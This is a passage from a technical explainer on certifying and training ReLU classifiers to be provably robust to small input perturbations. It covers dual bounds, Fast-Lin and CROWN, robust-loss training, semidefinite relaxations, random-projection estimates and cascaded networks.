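A small variation on Mao and colleagues' pair of identical ReLUs shows this. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the margin is ReLU(x) minus twice a second, identical ReLU(x). The true minimum is −1, at x = 1. The second unit's ν̂ is 2, which the pass halves to 1, while the first unit passes back −α, so the bound is −1 − |1 − α|. The fixed slope of 0.5 gives −1.5, while α = 1 gives the exact answer. The fixed slope is a convenient choice that is always valid, but how much precision it loses depends heavily on how the network was trained.

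### Bounding the hidden units

We have so far assumed that ℓ and u are known. Interval arithmetic gives them for the first hidden layer, and Wong and Kolter reuse the dual for deeper layers. The dual bounds any linear function of a network's last layer, so it can bound a hidden layer if we cut the network off there. Choosing c to pick out one unit in that layer gives a lower bound on the unit, and using −c and reversing the sign of the result gives an upper bound.

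Algorithm 1 in their paper does this for a whole layer at a time:

1. Compute ℓ and u for the first hidden layer by interval arithmetic.
2. Sort that layer's units into always on, always off and unstable, and form the diagonal matrix D.
3. Extend every stored term by one layer, multiplying it by D and the next layer's weights, and start a new term for each unstable unit.
4. Add up the constants, the attacker's term and the terms for unstable units to get ℓ and u for the next layer.
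5. Repeat until the last layer.

The stored terms save the algorithm from starting again at each layer.

A simpler method carries intervals forward, letting each unit vary over its whole range independently of the others. Wong and Kolter compared this method with the convex outer set on one of their random networks with four hidden layers. At ε = 0.05, the first output's true range was 1.81 to 1.85, and the convex outer set followed it closely. The layer-by-layer intervals gave −11.68 to 13.47, which is too wide to be useful for certification.

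The dual bounds with fixed slopes are not always tighter than interval bounds, however. Suppose the three-class network had a second hidden layer with a unit whose pre-activation is z₁ + z₂. Its true range is [0, 2], and interval arithmetic gives [0, 4]. The dual gives [−1, 3]. The lower bound is negative because the fixed slope replaces each ReLU from below by the line a/2, which is negative when a is. The algorithm would therefore treat the new unit as unstable and give it a triangle, although its pre-activation is never negative. Both sets of bounds are valid, so a verifier could take the larger lower bound and the smaller upper bound, which gives [0, 3].

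### Where the cost arises

The backward pass takes little computation for a few wrong classes, but Algorithm 1 must bound every hidden unit. Most of the computation goes into the absolute values in the attacker's term. To compute them for one unit, the algorithm needs each input's total effect on that unit separately, so that effects of opposite sign from different inputs don't cancel. It gets these effects by passing one test image per input dimension through the linearised network, with that input set to 1 and the rest to 0. This takes 784 images for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

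Each unstable unit similarly requires one more pass, starting from that unit's layer. The last term of J counts only the positive part of each ν, so the algorithm has to track each unstable unit's effect on the later layers separately. The terms for the constants and the original image contain no absolute values or positive parts, so the algorithm can propagate them through the network together.

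The computation is manageable for Wong and Kolter's MNIST network, which has about 4,800 ReLUs. But a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, and they call the direct method completely infeasible at the scale of ImageNet. Random projections later removed much of the computation by estimating these sums from far fewer passes. Salman and colleagues note that the running time also grows with the square of the number of layers, because bounding each new layer means working through all the earlier ones.

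### Other perturbation sets

Only the attacker's term depends directly on the shape of the perturbation set. If the attacker may choose any δ whose ℓp norm is at most ε, the term ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ becomes ε‖ν̂₁‖_q, where q here denotes the exponent of the dual norm:

$$\frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

For the ℓ∞ set, q is 1, as above. For the ℓ2 set, which limits the straight-line distance from the original image, q is 2. For the ℓ1 set, which limits the total change over all pixels, q is infinity, and the norm is the largest entry of ν̂₁ in absolute value, because the attacker does best to put the whole allowed change into the most sensitive pixel.

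The first layer's bounds need the same substitution. In the three-class network with an ℓ2 limit of 1, each pre-activation ranges over about [−1.41, 1.41] instead of [−2, 2]. The bound on the margin over A improves from 0.5 to 3.5 − 1 − 1.41 = 1.09. For the margin over B, the fixed slope of 0.5 gives a bound of 0.79, while a slope of 0 gives 1.09, which is the true minimum. Both slopes gave the same bound with the ℓ∞ set, so the best slope also depends on which perturbations are allowed.

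### The same bound from the other side

At the same 2018 conference as Wong and Kolter, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, presented a method called Fast-Lin that never mentions multipliers in its derivation. It encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines:

$$\frac{u}{u-\ell}\,a\;\le\;\max(0,a)\;\le\;\frac{u}{u-\ell}\,(a-\ell).$$

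The backward pass bounds a margin from below, starting from the margin's formula in terms of the last hidden layer's outputs. It replaces each output that has a positive coefficient with its lower line and each output that has a negative coefficient with its upper line. The result is a linear function of that layer's pre-activations, and therefore of the previous layer's outputs. The pass repeats this replacement for each earlier layer until the bound depends only on the input.

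In the three-class network, the lower line is a/2 and the upper line is 1 + a/2. The margin over A has two negative coefficients, so both outputs take the upper line:

$$3.5-z_1-z_2\;\ge\;3.5-\Big(1+\frac{a_1}{2}\Big)-\Big(1+\frac{a_2}{2}\Big)=1.5-x_1 .$$

The lowest value in the perturbation set is 0.5, at x₁ = 1. For the margin over B, the same procedure gives 1.5 + x₂, which is also at least 0.5. The input coefficients are those of ν̂₁ in the table with their signs reversed. The constant 1.5 for A is the 3.5 from the network minus the 2 for unstable units.

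The bounds agree because choosing a line by the sign of a coefficient is the same decision as splitting ν̂ into positive and negative parts. Weng and colleagues' diagonal matrix has the same entries as Wong and Kolter's D. Salman and colleagues proved that, for any slope α of the lower line, substitution gives Wong and Kolter's bound with the same α, and that α = u/(u − ℓ) gives Fast-Lin. They also identify two other verifiers, DeepZ and Neurify, that use the same pair of parallel lines.

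Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, report that, under mild conditions, substitution finds the same bound as a standard solver would if each unit had only these two lines as constraints. Any precision lost relative to the triangle program therefore comes from replacing the triangle's two lower sides with one line before knowing which side will matter in the worst case.

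Weng and colleagues tested Fast-Lin and a second method based on how fast the network's output can change. On larger networks, the two were 33 to 14,000 times faster than methods that solve linear programs, and their bounds were usually within about 10% of those methods' bounds. They handled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with up to seven layers and more than 10,000 units in tens of seconds on a single processor core.

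### Choosing better slopes

The substitution argument still works if the two lines aren't parallel. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, a framework in which each unit's lower line can have its own slope. Fast-Lin is a special case of CROWN, and choosing the slopes adaptively gave tighter certificates. According to Salman and colleagues, DeepPoly, a verifier developed separately, is as precise as CROWN.

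A common rule picks the lines that leave the smallest area between them. For a ReLU, the upper line is already the best possible, so only α remains to be chosen. The integral of the lower line αa from ℓ to u is α(u² − ℓ²)/2, and the area between the lines is smallest when this is largest. So α should be 1 when u is larger than −ℓ, and 0 when it is smaller. This is sensible for a unit considered alone, because the line z = a closely follows a unit that is on for most of its range.

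But the smallest area does not always give the best bound on the margin. Adding 0.1 to the first pre-activation of the three-class network changes its range to [−1.9, 2.1]. The adaptive rule then sets α = 1 for that unit, which gives a bound of −0.4 on the margin over B. Fast-Lin's slope, 2.1/4 = 0.525, gives 0.50, and the true minimum is 0.6. Only Fast-Lin certifies the margin here, although CROWN did better overall in its tests.

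Later verifiers optimise the slopes. They compute the bound, find how it changes with each α, adjust the slopes by gradient steps and compute the bound again. Kern and colleagues describe this as the basis of current state-of-the-art tools such as α-CROWN. For the margin over B in the original network, J falls by 2 for each unit increase in α when α is above 0.5, so one gradient step of size 0.25 from α = 1 lowers α to 0.5 and raises the bound from −0.5 to 0.5. Better slopes also improve the hidden units' ranges. For the extra unit with pre-activation z₁ + z₂, setting both slopes to 0 raises the lower bound from −1 to 0.

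The idea extends beyond ReLUs to any function that two lines can enclose. CROWN covered the sigmoid and other smooth units. Kern and colleagues handle more recent ones, such as the GELU used in many language models, by fixing a slope m and then shifting the line up just far enough:

$$b(m)=\max_{\ell\le a\le u}\big(f(a)-m\,a\big).$$

The line ma + b(m) then lies on or above the function f throughout the range, and replacing the maximum with the minimum gives a line on or below f. For a ReLU on [−2, 2] with m = 0.5, the formula gives b = 1, and the line 0.5a + 1 is the upper side of the triangle. These bounds hold for any slope, so gradient steps can change m freely. Kern and colleagues report verifying up to 7.8 times as many properties as earlier methods.

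However, each gradient step on the slopes repeats the whole calculation. A verifier can run dozens of repetitions because it checks a finished network only once per input. Training would have to run them for every example after every change to the weights, and Wong and Kolter's fixed slope avoids that extra computation.

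## Training a network to minimise the bound

With a fixed slope, the backward pass gives a guaranteed lower bound on every margin with a modest amount of computation. However, these bounds prove very little about a network trained in the ordinary way. Wong and Kolter trained an MNIST network that misclassified 1.07% of clean test digits, but they could not certify any test digit at ε = 0.1. PGD raised the network's error to 81.68%, which left about 18% of the digits neither successfully attacked nor certified.

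The same thing happens on a small scale when a solver computes the linear program exactly. Locus Lab (2019), Kolter's research group, trained a network with 100 hidden units to separate twelve points in a plane and then certified eight of them. The perturbation sets of three others crossed the decision boundary, so no method could have certified them. The twelfth point was visibly safe, but the relaxation was too loose to prove it.

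Wong and Kolter therefore put the bound into the training loss. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to make the network robust and the bound tight enough to prove it.

### From bounded margins to a bounded loss

Training needs a single number per example, while the backward pass returns one bound for each wrong class. Theorem 2 in Wong and Kolter's paper combines them. It applies to any loss with two properties:

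- Adding the same constant to all logits leaves the loss unchanged.
- Raising the logit of a wrong class, with the other logits fixed, never lowers the loss.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, has both. If mᵢ is the margin over wrong class i, it equals

$$L=\log\Big(1+\sum_{i\ne y}e^{-m_i}\Big),$$

which depends only on the margins and grows when any of them shrinks. The zero-one loss, which is 1 for a misclassified example and 0 otherwise, has both properties too. The squared distance between the logits and a fixed target does not, because adding 1 to every logit changes it.

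Let Jᵢ be the lower bound on the margin over class i, and let −J stand for a list of logits with 0 for the true class and −Jᵢ for each wrong class i. The theorem states that

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\;\le\; L(-J,\,y).$$

The proof starts with the network's logits on any permitted input. Subtracting the true class's logit from all of them leaves the loss unchanged. The true class then has logit 0, and each wrong class i has logit −mᵢ. Because Jᵢ is a lower bound on the margin mᵢ, −mᵢ is at most −Jᵢ. Raising a wrong class's logit never lowers the loss, so replacing each −mᵢ with −Jᵢ gives a loss, L(−J, y), that is at least as large as the original. This is true for every permitted input, so L(−J, y) is an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

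Wong and Kolter call the right-hand side the robust loss. For cross-entropy, it is log(1 + Σ exp(−Jᵢ)).

In the three-class network, the original input has margins of 3.5 over A and 2.5 over B, so its clean loss is log(1 + e^−3.5 + e^−2.5) = 0.106. At ε = 1, the worst permitted input is (1, −1), where the margins are 1.5 and 0.5 and the loss is 0.604. The linear program gives a lower bound of 0.5 on both margins, so the robust loss is log(1 + 2e^−0.5) = 0.794.

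### Where the bound on the loss is loose

The robust loss can exceed the true worst-case loss for two reasons. The relaxation can put Jᵢ below the true minimum of the corresponding margin, and the loss combines the lowest values of all the margins even when no single input produces them all.

The second effect occurs without any ReLUs. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, and its margins over two wrong classes are 1 + x and 1 − x. When either margin is 0, the other is 2, so the true worst-case loss is log(1 + 1 + e^−2) = 0.759. Bounding the margins separately sets both to 0, which gives log 3 = 1.099.

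In the three-class network, the two effects raise the loss above its correct value only in combination. The true minimum margins, 1.5 and 0.5, both occur at the input (1, −1), so combining exact minimums would give the correct loss of 0.604. The highest loss at any single point of the relaxed set is also 0.604, and it occurs at two corners, one with margins of 0.5 and 1.5 and the other with margins of 1.5 and 0.5. The robust loss combines the 0.5 from each corner, which gives 0.794.

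Bounding each margin separately does not affect certification, though, because an attack succeeds if it makes any one margin negative. Certified error therefore increases only when the bounds on individual margins are loose.

The certified error is also at most the average robust loss divided by log 2, which is about 0.693. If any Jᵢ is zero or negative, then e^−Jᵢ is at least 1 and the robust loss for that example is at least log 2. Any example with a smaller robust loss therefore has a certificate. An example with a larger loss can also have one, as the three-class network does with a loss of 0.794.

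### One step of training

Each update of the weights goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training examples and the current value of ε.
2. Compute ℓ and u for every hidden unit, layer by layer.
3. Run the backward pass for every wrong class to get J.
4. Evaluate the loss at −J and average it over the batch.
5. Differentiate this average with respect to all the weights, including their effect on ℓ and u.
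6. Change the weights a little in the direction that lowers the average.

The formulas in steps 2 and 3 use only sums, products, quotients, absolute values and maximums, and the cross-entropy in step 4 adds only exponentials and a logarithm. Standard software can differentiate all of these automatically. In their published code, *Provably robust neural networks*, Wong and Kolter describe the robust loss as a drop-in replacement for cross-entropy. The rest of an ordinary training program can stay the same, although each training step takes far more computation.

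Step 5 matters because much of the bound's looseness comes from ℓ and u. Suppose we multiply the first-layer weights of the three-class network by a factor s. At ε = 1, the hidden ranges become [−2s, 2s], and the bound on the margin over A becomes 3.5 − 3s. The attacker's term contributes −1 to the slope and the triangles contribute −2. If we held ℓ and u at −2 and 2 while differentiating, we would get a slope of −1 instead of −3, so the gradient would reflect only a third of the improvement from shrinking the weights.

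The bound is continuous where a unit changes from unstable to stable. As ℓ rises to 0, the factor u/(u − ℓ) approaches 1, its value for a unit that is always on, and the unit's extra term vanishes. As u falls to 0, the factor approaches 0, its value for a unit that is always off. So gradient descent can move a unit between unstable and stable, just as it can handle the bend in an ordinary ReLU.

Adversarial training has a weaker justification for its gradients than training on the bound does. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* explains that adversarial training relies on Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient of a maximum is the ordinary gradient at the point where the maximum occurs. The theorem requires the exact maximum, which PGD may not find. The robust loss is an explicit function of the weights, so its gradient is correct for the quantity that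 training minimises, though that quantity is an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

### Raising ε gradually

On MNIST, Wong and Kolter started with ε = 0.05 and raised it to 0.1 over the first 50 of 100 passes through the data. They found that training could fail to converge without such a schedule.

Multiplying all the logits of the three-class network by a factor s multiplies both margins and their bounds by s. At ε = 1, both bounds are positive, so a larger s lowers the robust loss and gradient descent moves the logits further apart. At ε = 3, the bounds are −5.5 and −3.5, and the robust loss is 5.63. Halving the logits reduces it to 3.11, and setting them all to zero reduces it to log 3, or 1.10. Gradient descent therefore shrinks the logits towards a network that gives every input the same scores, which no attack can change but which don't distinguish between the classes.

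A network with random starting weights is in the second situation even at a small ε, because its bounds are so loose. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, calculated how loose they are for interval bound propagation, the simpler method that carries intervals forward from layer to layer. If a layer's units have n inputs each, with independent random weights W symmetric about zero, the expected width of their ranges is

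$$\mathbb{E}(\Delta_i)=\frac{n}{2}\,\mathbb{E}(|W|)\;\mathbb{E}(\Delta_{i-1}).$$

The width of a range before the ReLU is proportional to the number of inputs, n, and to the average absolute weight. The ReLU halves this width on average. With Xavier initialisation, a standard way to set starting weights, the ranges widen by a factor of √n/4 from one layer to the next, so a fully connected layer with 32,768 inputs makes them 45 times wider. Standard initialisation keeps ordinary signals at a stable size because positive and negative contributions cancel, but interval bounds add up absolute values, which cannot cancel.

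Wong and Kolter's bounds track some of the cancellation, so the factor of 45 overstates the problem for them. In both cases, the remedy is to start training at a small ε and increase it gradually. At a small ε, the bounded margins are close to the clean ones, and the network can learn to tell the classes apart. Each later increase then starts from weights for which the bounds are already fairly tight. Shi and colleagues describe the long schedule as a computationally intensive search for better starting weights.

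Later schedules were much longer. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) trained on CIFAR-10 for 2,000 passes, with 200 on clean images and 800 for raising ε to its final value. Its final ε in training was 10% larger than the one used in testing. Shi and colleagues reduced the total to 160 passes with three changes. They drew the starting weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the factor between layers exactly 1. They also normalised the values in every layer and penalised wide ranges while ε was rising.

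### The results of 2018

Wong and Kolter tested the method on four datasets. Fashion-MNIST contains small grey images of clothing, HAR contains phone-sensor measurements of six human activities, and SVHN contains colour photographs of house numbers. For each dataset they trained one network on the ordinary loss and one on the robust loss. The table shows the error on test data in per cent.

| Dataset | ε | Training loss | Clean error | PGD error | Certified error |
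|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | ordinary | 1.07 | 81.68 | 100 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | robust | 1.80 | 4.11 | 5.82 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | ordinary | 9.36 | 81.85 | 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | robust | 21.73 | 31.63 | 34.53 |
| HAR | 0.05 | ordinary | 4.95 | 63.82 | 81.56 |
| HAR | 0.05 | robust | 7.80 | 21.52 | 21.90 |
| SVHN | 0.01 | ordinary | 16.01 | 83.43 | 100 |
| SVHN | 0.01 | robust | 20.38 | 33.74 | 40.67 |

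The paper's SVHN figures are inconsistent. The table lists a certified error of 40.67% and a PGD error of 33.74%, as above, but the text gives 42.09% and 34.52%.

The MNIST network has two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. The layers have 16 and 32 filters, and each halves the image's height and width. A layer of 100 units follows, and then the ten logits. Wong and Kolter used the same design for Fashion-MNIST and a similar convolutional network for SVHN. For HAR, they used a single hidden layer of 500 units.

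The true worst-case error lies between the values in the last two columns. For the robust MNIST network, it is at least 4.11% and at most 5.82%, so loose bounds account for at most 1.71 percentage points of the certified error. The difference between the columns is 2.90 points on Fashion-MNIST, 0.38 on HAR and about 7 on SVHN. HAR probably has the smallest difference because its network has a single hidden layer, whose ranges interval arithmetic gives exactly, so no looseness accumulates from one layer to the next.

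Training the MNIST network took about five hours on one graphics processor, but these networks were small even by the standards of 2018. The SVHN perturbations were also tiny, at about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps. Within months, Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) reduced the MNIST figure to 3.1% in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, and current methods go further. The percentages apply only to the test images, and a guarantee for new images needs a further argument.

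### A semidefinite bound from the same period

Raghunathan and colleagues developed their certified defence at the same time, with a different bound. They start from the gradient of a margin, whose entries are the rates at which the margin changes with each pixel. If no pixel changes by more than ε, the margin can fall by at most ε times the largest sum of absolute gradient entries anywhere in the perturbation set.

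In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient depends on the input only through the slopes of the hidden units, which are 0 or 1 for ReLUs. Raghunathan and colleagues let each slope take any value from 0 to 1, even if no permitted input produces that combination. Finding the largest sum then requires maximising an expression that contains products of unknowns, which resembles a known NP-hard problem. They replace the products with the entries of a matrix P and require P to be positive semidefinite, a convex condition that every matrix of such products satisfies. The result is a semidefinite program, a generalisation of a linear program that standard algorithms can also solve.

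This program depends on the weights but not on the image, so one solution per pair of classes covers the whole dataset. Ten digits require 45 programs, whereas Wong and Kolter's method needs nine bounds for every image. Raghunathan and colleagues use the dual during training, as Wong and Kolter do, and each step needs only the largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector for one matrix per pair of classes.

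Neither relaxation is always tighter. On the three-class network at ε = 1, the semidefinite program subtracts 1 + √2 (about 2.41) from each clean margin. This gives a lower bound of 1.09 on the margin over A and 0.09 on the margin over B, while the linear program gives 0.5 for both.

The semidefinite method's certified error of 35% on MNIST is far above Wong and Kolter's 5.82%, mostly because Raghunathan and colleagues could handle only one hidden layer, while Wong and Kolter's bound extends to deeper networks. For a fairer comparison, Wong and Kolter supplied a network with the same single hidden layer of 500 units, trained on the linear programming bound:

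| Bound used in training | PGD error | Semidefinite bound on error | Linear programming bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Linear programming | 22% | 93% | 26% |

The network trained on the linear programming bound has the better guarantee, although it does worse against PGD. Each bound does badly on the network trained on the other. For the network trained on the semidefinite bound, that bound proves that no attack can raise the error above 35%, while the linear programming bound guarantees only that the error is at most 99%. A high certified error is therefore little evidence that a network is vulnerable if the network was trained on a different bound.

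Salman and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared values of ε. On ten MNIST digits, the smallest ε at which PGD succeeded was less than 1.5 times the certified ε for networks trained on the linear programming bound, and 1.5 to 5 times for networks with ordinary or adversarial training. In *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, published later in 2018, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang presented a tighter relaxation that gave meaningful guarantees on three networks trained without it. Useful certificates can therefore come from either training the network on the bound or tightening the bound.

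### What training changes in the network

Wong and Kolter's robustly trained networks have few unstable units. This is because each unstable unit with a positive ν lowers the bound by |ℓ|ν in the formula for J, while stable units contribute no such term.

This effect can be large. In the three-class network, if we again add 2 to both hidden pre-activations and raise the constant in the margin over A by 4, the linear program becomes exact. The clean margins and the true worst-case loss stay the same, but the robust loss falls from 0.794 to 0.604. Training on the robust loss would therefore favour a change that makes the network easier to certify but no more robust. The drawback of this change is that the network becomes linear over the whole perturbation set.

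Training also makes the filters of the first convolutional layer sparse, with most of their weights close to zero. Wong and Kolter attribute this to the term for the attacker's perturbation, ε‖ν̂₁‖₁. Minimising this sum of absolute values pushes small entries towards zero as strongly as large ones, so training keeps an input connection only if its benefit to the loss outweighs its harm to robustness.

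Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, produced the same two changes on purpose, without training on a certified bound. With up to an hour per image, an exact verifier could prove an adversarially trained MNIST network robust at ε = 0.1 on only 19 of 100 test images. After they penalised the absolute size of the weights during training and removed the smallest weights, the verifier succeeded on 89% of the test images within two minutes each. Clean accuracy fell only from 99.17% to 98.99%.

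To make units stable, Xiao and colleagues added the penalty −tanh(1 + ℓu) for each unit. The product ℓu is negative when the unit is unstable and positive when it is stable, so lowering the penalty pushes both bounds to the same side of zero. This made verification another 4 to 13 times faster. Their results show that sparsity and stability make networks easier to verify even when the training loss does not include a provable bound.

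Training on the bound raised clean error on all four of Wong and Kolter's datasets. On Fashion-MNIST it rose from 9.36% to 21.73%. Some of the increase may come from robustness itself, since a network that must ignore small changes cannot use every detail of an image. On MNIST, though, robustness alone seems unlikely to explain it. The network in *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, trained adversarially at ε = 0.1, had a clean error of 0.85% and a PGD error of 2.83%, compared with 1.80% and 4.11% for Wong and Kolter's. That network was larger and had no certificate, so the comparison is only suggestive.

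A more likely cause is that the bound excludes many accurate networks. Shi and colleagues found one way this happens with interval bounds. A unit that is always off outputs 0, so its range after the ReLU has no width, while a unit that is always on passes its whole range to the next layer. Training therefore switches off far more units than it leaves on, especially when ε rises quickly. Units that are off for an image don't affect its classification and receive no gradient from it, so a network with too many of them has less capacity to learn the classes.

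## Extending the method to larger networks

Wong and Kolter's exact bound needs a separate pass for every input value and every unstable unit, so doubling the number of hidden units roughly quadruples the work. Their derivation also covers only plain chains of layers, while many of the best image classifiers in 2018 were residual networks, in which some values skip layers.

Wong and colleagues addressed both problems later that year. They gave each operation in a network its own dual rule, so that software can assemble the bound for many architectures, and they replaced the sums that were slow to compute with random estimates during training. They also combined several networks into a cascade, which gave their best-known results. Other researchers later showed that the cascade's certificates are invalid.

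### A dual rule for each operation

The backward pass repeatedly replaces a linear function of an operation's outputs with a linear function of its inputs that is never larger. Let f be the operation, ν_out the multipliers at its outputs and ν_in those at its inputs. A dual rule supplies ν_in and a number h such that, for every z that the operation can receive,

$$-\nu_{\text{out}}^\top f(z)\;\ge\;-\nu_{\text{in}}^\top z-h .$$

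For a given ν_in, the smallest valid h is the maximum of ν_outᵀf(z) − ν_inᵀz over z. This is an example of a Fenchel conjugate, which is defined for any function g and slope s as

$$g^*(s)=\max_z\,\big(s^\top z-g(z)\big).$$

The conjugate is the distance by which a line of slope s through the origin must move down to stay below g. Here g(z) is −ν_outᵀf(z) and s is −ν_in. If the exact maximum is hard to compute, any h larger than that maximum also gives a valid but looser bound.

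Starting from −c at the logits and applying the rules back to the input gives

$$J=-x^\top\hat\nu_1-\varepsilon\|\hat\nu_1\|_1-\sum h .$$

These are the rules for some common operations:

| Operation | ν_in | h |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and constants, Wz + b | Wᵀν_out | bᵀν_out |
| ReLU | Dν_out | −Σ ℓ[ν_in]₊ over unstable units |
| Fixed scaling and shift, Sz + t | Sν_out | tᵀν_out |
| Clipping to [−1, 1], for a unit with range [−u, u] and u > 1 | 2ν_out/(1 + u) | (1 − 2/(1 + u))·\|ν_out\| |

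For a plain ReLU network, the first two rules reproduce Wong and Kolter's dual network. The third covers batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values using their mean and spread over a batch of images. This rule applies only if those statistics are held fixed. Wong and colleagues found that batch normalisation could help training converge but made the bound worse. Batch normalisation centres pre-activations near zero, where the ReLU relaxation is loosest.

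A residual block adds its input to the output of a few layers. A typical block computes z + W₂ReLU(W₁z + b₁) + b₂, and its dual is

$$\nu_{\text{in}}=\nu_{\text{out}}+W_1^\top D\,W_2^\top\nu_{\text{out}} .$$

The dual block also has a skip connection, which carries ν_out unchanged in the opposite direction. The constants b₁ and b₂ contribute only to h.

Adding the two paths before taking absolute values lets them cancel. Suppose a single input z lies between −1 and 1, and the margin is z + ReLU(−2z), which equals |z|. Bounding the two terms separately gives −1 + 0 = −1. In the dual, ν_out is −1, and the ReLU's input lies in [−2, 2], so D halves the multiplier to −0.5. Multiplying by the weight −2 gives 1, which cancels the −1 from the skip connection. So ν_in and h are both 0, and the bound is 0, the true minimum.

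Wong and colleagues compare assembling these local rules to automatic differentiation, which builds a network's gradient from the gradients of its parts. If every rule is linear, as with the fixed ReLU slope, one layer-by-layer sweep gives ℓ and u for the entire network.

### Estimating the sums with random projections

Most of the remaining computation goes into ‖ν̂₁‖₁ in the attacker's term. A single pass through the linearised network can compute any weighted sum of the inputs' effects, but with ordinary weights, positive and negative effects cancel.

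Random weights from a Cauchy distribution avoid this problem. The Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped, with such heavy tails that it has no mean. If the weights Rⱼ are independent standard Cauchy variables, then

$$\sum_j \hat\nu_{1,j}R_j \quad\text{has the same distribution as}\quad \|\hat\nu_1\|_1\,C,$$

where C is one standard Cauchy variable. C lies between −1 and 1 exactly half the time, so the median of |C| is 1, and the median of the weighted sum's absolute value is ‖ν̂₁‖₁. Wong and colleagues pass r sets of random weights through the network and take the median of the r absolute results:

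$$\|\hat\nu_1\|_1\approx\operatorname{median}\big(|\hat\nu_1^\top R|\big).$$

The term for unstable units, Σℓⱼ[νⱼ]₊, contains positive parts instead of absolute values, but [ν]₊ = (|ν| + ν)/2. Because ℓⱼ is negative for an unstable unit, ℓⱼ|νⱼ| = −|ℓⱼνⱼ|, and therefore

$$\sum_{\text{unstable}}\ell_j[\nu_j]_+=\tfrac12\Big(-\sum_j|d_j\nu_j|+\sum_j d_j\nu_j\Big),\qquad
d_j=\begin{cases}\ell_j&\text{unstable}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

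The first sum is another ℓ1 norm, which the median can estimate, and the second takes one ordinary pass.

Wong and colleagues' theorem lists different weights, u/(u − ℓ) for stable units and 0 for unstable ones. This must be a misprint, since their appendix derives the weights above. The margin over A in the three-class network at ε = 1 confirms it. Both hidden units have ν = 0.5 and ℓ = −2, so the formula gives ½(−2 − 2) = −2, the correct value. The misprinted weights would give 0 and raise J to 2.5, above the true minimum of 1.5.

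With r = 50, the attacker's term for CIFAR-10 needs 50 random images instead of 3,072 test images. Each hidden layer with unstable units needs another 50 random vectors and one ordinary one. For a fixed r, the amount of computation therefore grows in proportion to the size of the network. Training also needs less memory, because only the median result contributes to the gradient.

In a test on a single convolutional layer, the exact method ran out of memory at about 50,000 hidden units, while the estimate took 0.96 seconds for 4.2 million. On MNIST, training with only 10 projections gave a test error comparable to that of exact training. Each pass through the data took less than a minute and 700 megabytes of memory.

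### Why an estimate is not a certificate

The median is too low about as often as it is too high. Its standard error is about 22% of the true norm for r = 50 and about 50% for r = 10. Training can tolerate such errors because they vary from step to step, but an underestimate makes J too large, which can produce a false certificate.

In the three-class network at ε = 1.3, the permitted input (1.3, −1.3) has a margin over B of −0.1, and the exact J is also −0.1. If the estimate of ‖ν̂₁‖₁ is 10% too low, J becomes 0.03, which seems to prove that no attack can push this margin below zero.

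A valid certificate therefore needs the exact bound. Computing it takes less memory after training, when the computer no longer has to store intermediate results for gradients. Wong and colleagues also offer a certificate that holds with high probability, based on geometric means instead of medians. Their MNIST example involves 6,572 estimates, all of which must hold at once. To keep the total risk of failure to 1%, they compute each estimate ten times, using 200 random projections each time, then take the largest result and increase it by 28%. This requires 2,000 random vectors for the attacker's term, while the exact bound needs only 784 passes, so the probabilistic certificate is useful only for larger inputs.

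### Results for single networks

Wong and colleagues used Wong and Kolter's small network, a larger one with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, and a residual network with four blocks. On CIFAR-10, these have about 6,200, 62,500 and 107,500 hidden units respectively. The training times below are the reported time per pass multiplied by the 60 passes in each run. Errors are percentages.

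| Dataset and ε | Network | Projections | Training time | Clean error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | small | none (exact) | not reported | 1.26 | 4.48 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | small | 50 | 1.2 hours | 1.37 | 4.99 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | large | 50 | 11 hours | 1.08 | 3.67 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | small | 50 | 0.8 hours | 38.91 | 52.75 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | large | 50 | 8 hours | 31.28 | 46.59 |
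| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | residual | 50 | 28 hours | 31.72 | 46.11 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | residual | 50 | 28 hours | 71.33 | 78.22 |

On MNIST, the same small network that Wong and Kolter used, trained with exact bounds, lowered the robust error from their 5.82% to 4.48%, probably because of changes to the training schedule. Much of the total improvement therefore came without scaling. Projections raised the error by about half a percentage point, but the larger network lowered it by more than that.

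Larger networks did not always do better. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the certified error was 79.25% for the small network and 83.43% for the large one. Widening the MNIST network lowered its certified error only up to a point, after which overfitting raised it.

Wong and colleagues do not explicitly state whether the certified errors in the table come from exact bounds or from projections. Mangal, Wang and colleagues later re-evaluated nine groups of the released networks in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022). In eight groups, the best single network's certified error was within one percentage point of the published figure.

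### Cascades and their invalid certificates

The robust loss penalises large weights so strongly that many filters become zero, which leaves much of a large network unused. Wong and colleagues tried to address this by training several networks in sequence, each on the examples that the earlier ones could not certify. To classify a new image, this cascade returns the label from the first network that certifies its own prediction.

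This produced the main results, lowering verified error from 5.8% to 3.1% on MNIST and from 80% to 36.4% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. Wong and colleagues attribute the 80% figure, the best earlier verified error, to Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues. The 36.4% is the share of test images for which the cascade of residual networks returned no certified correct label.

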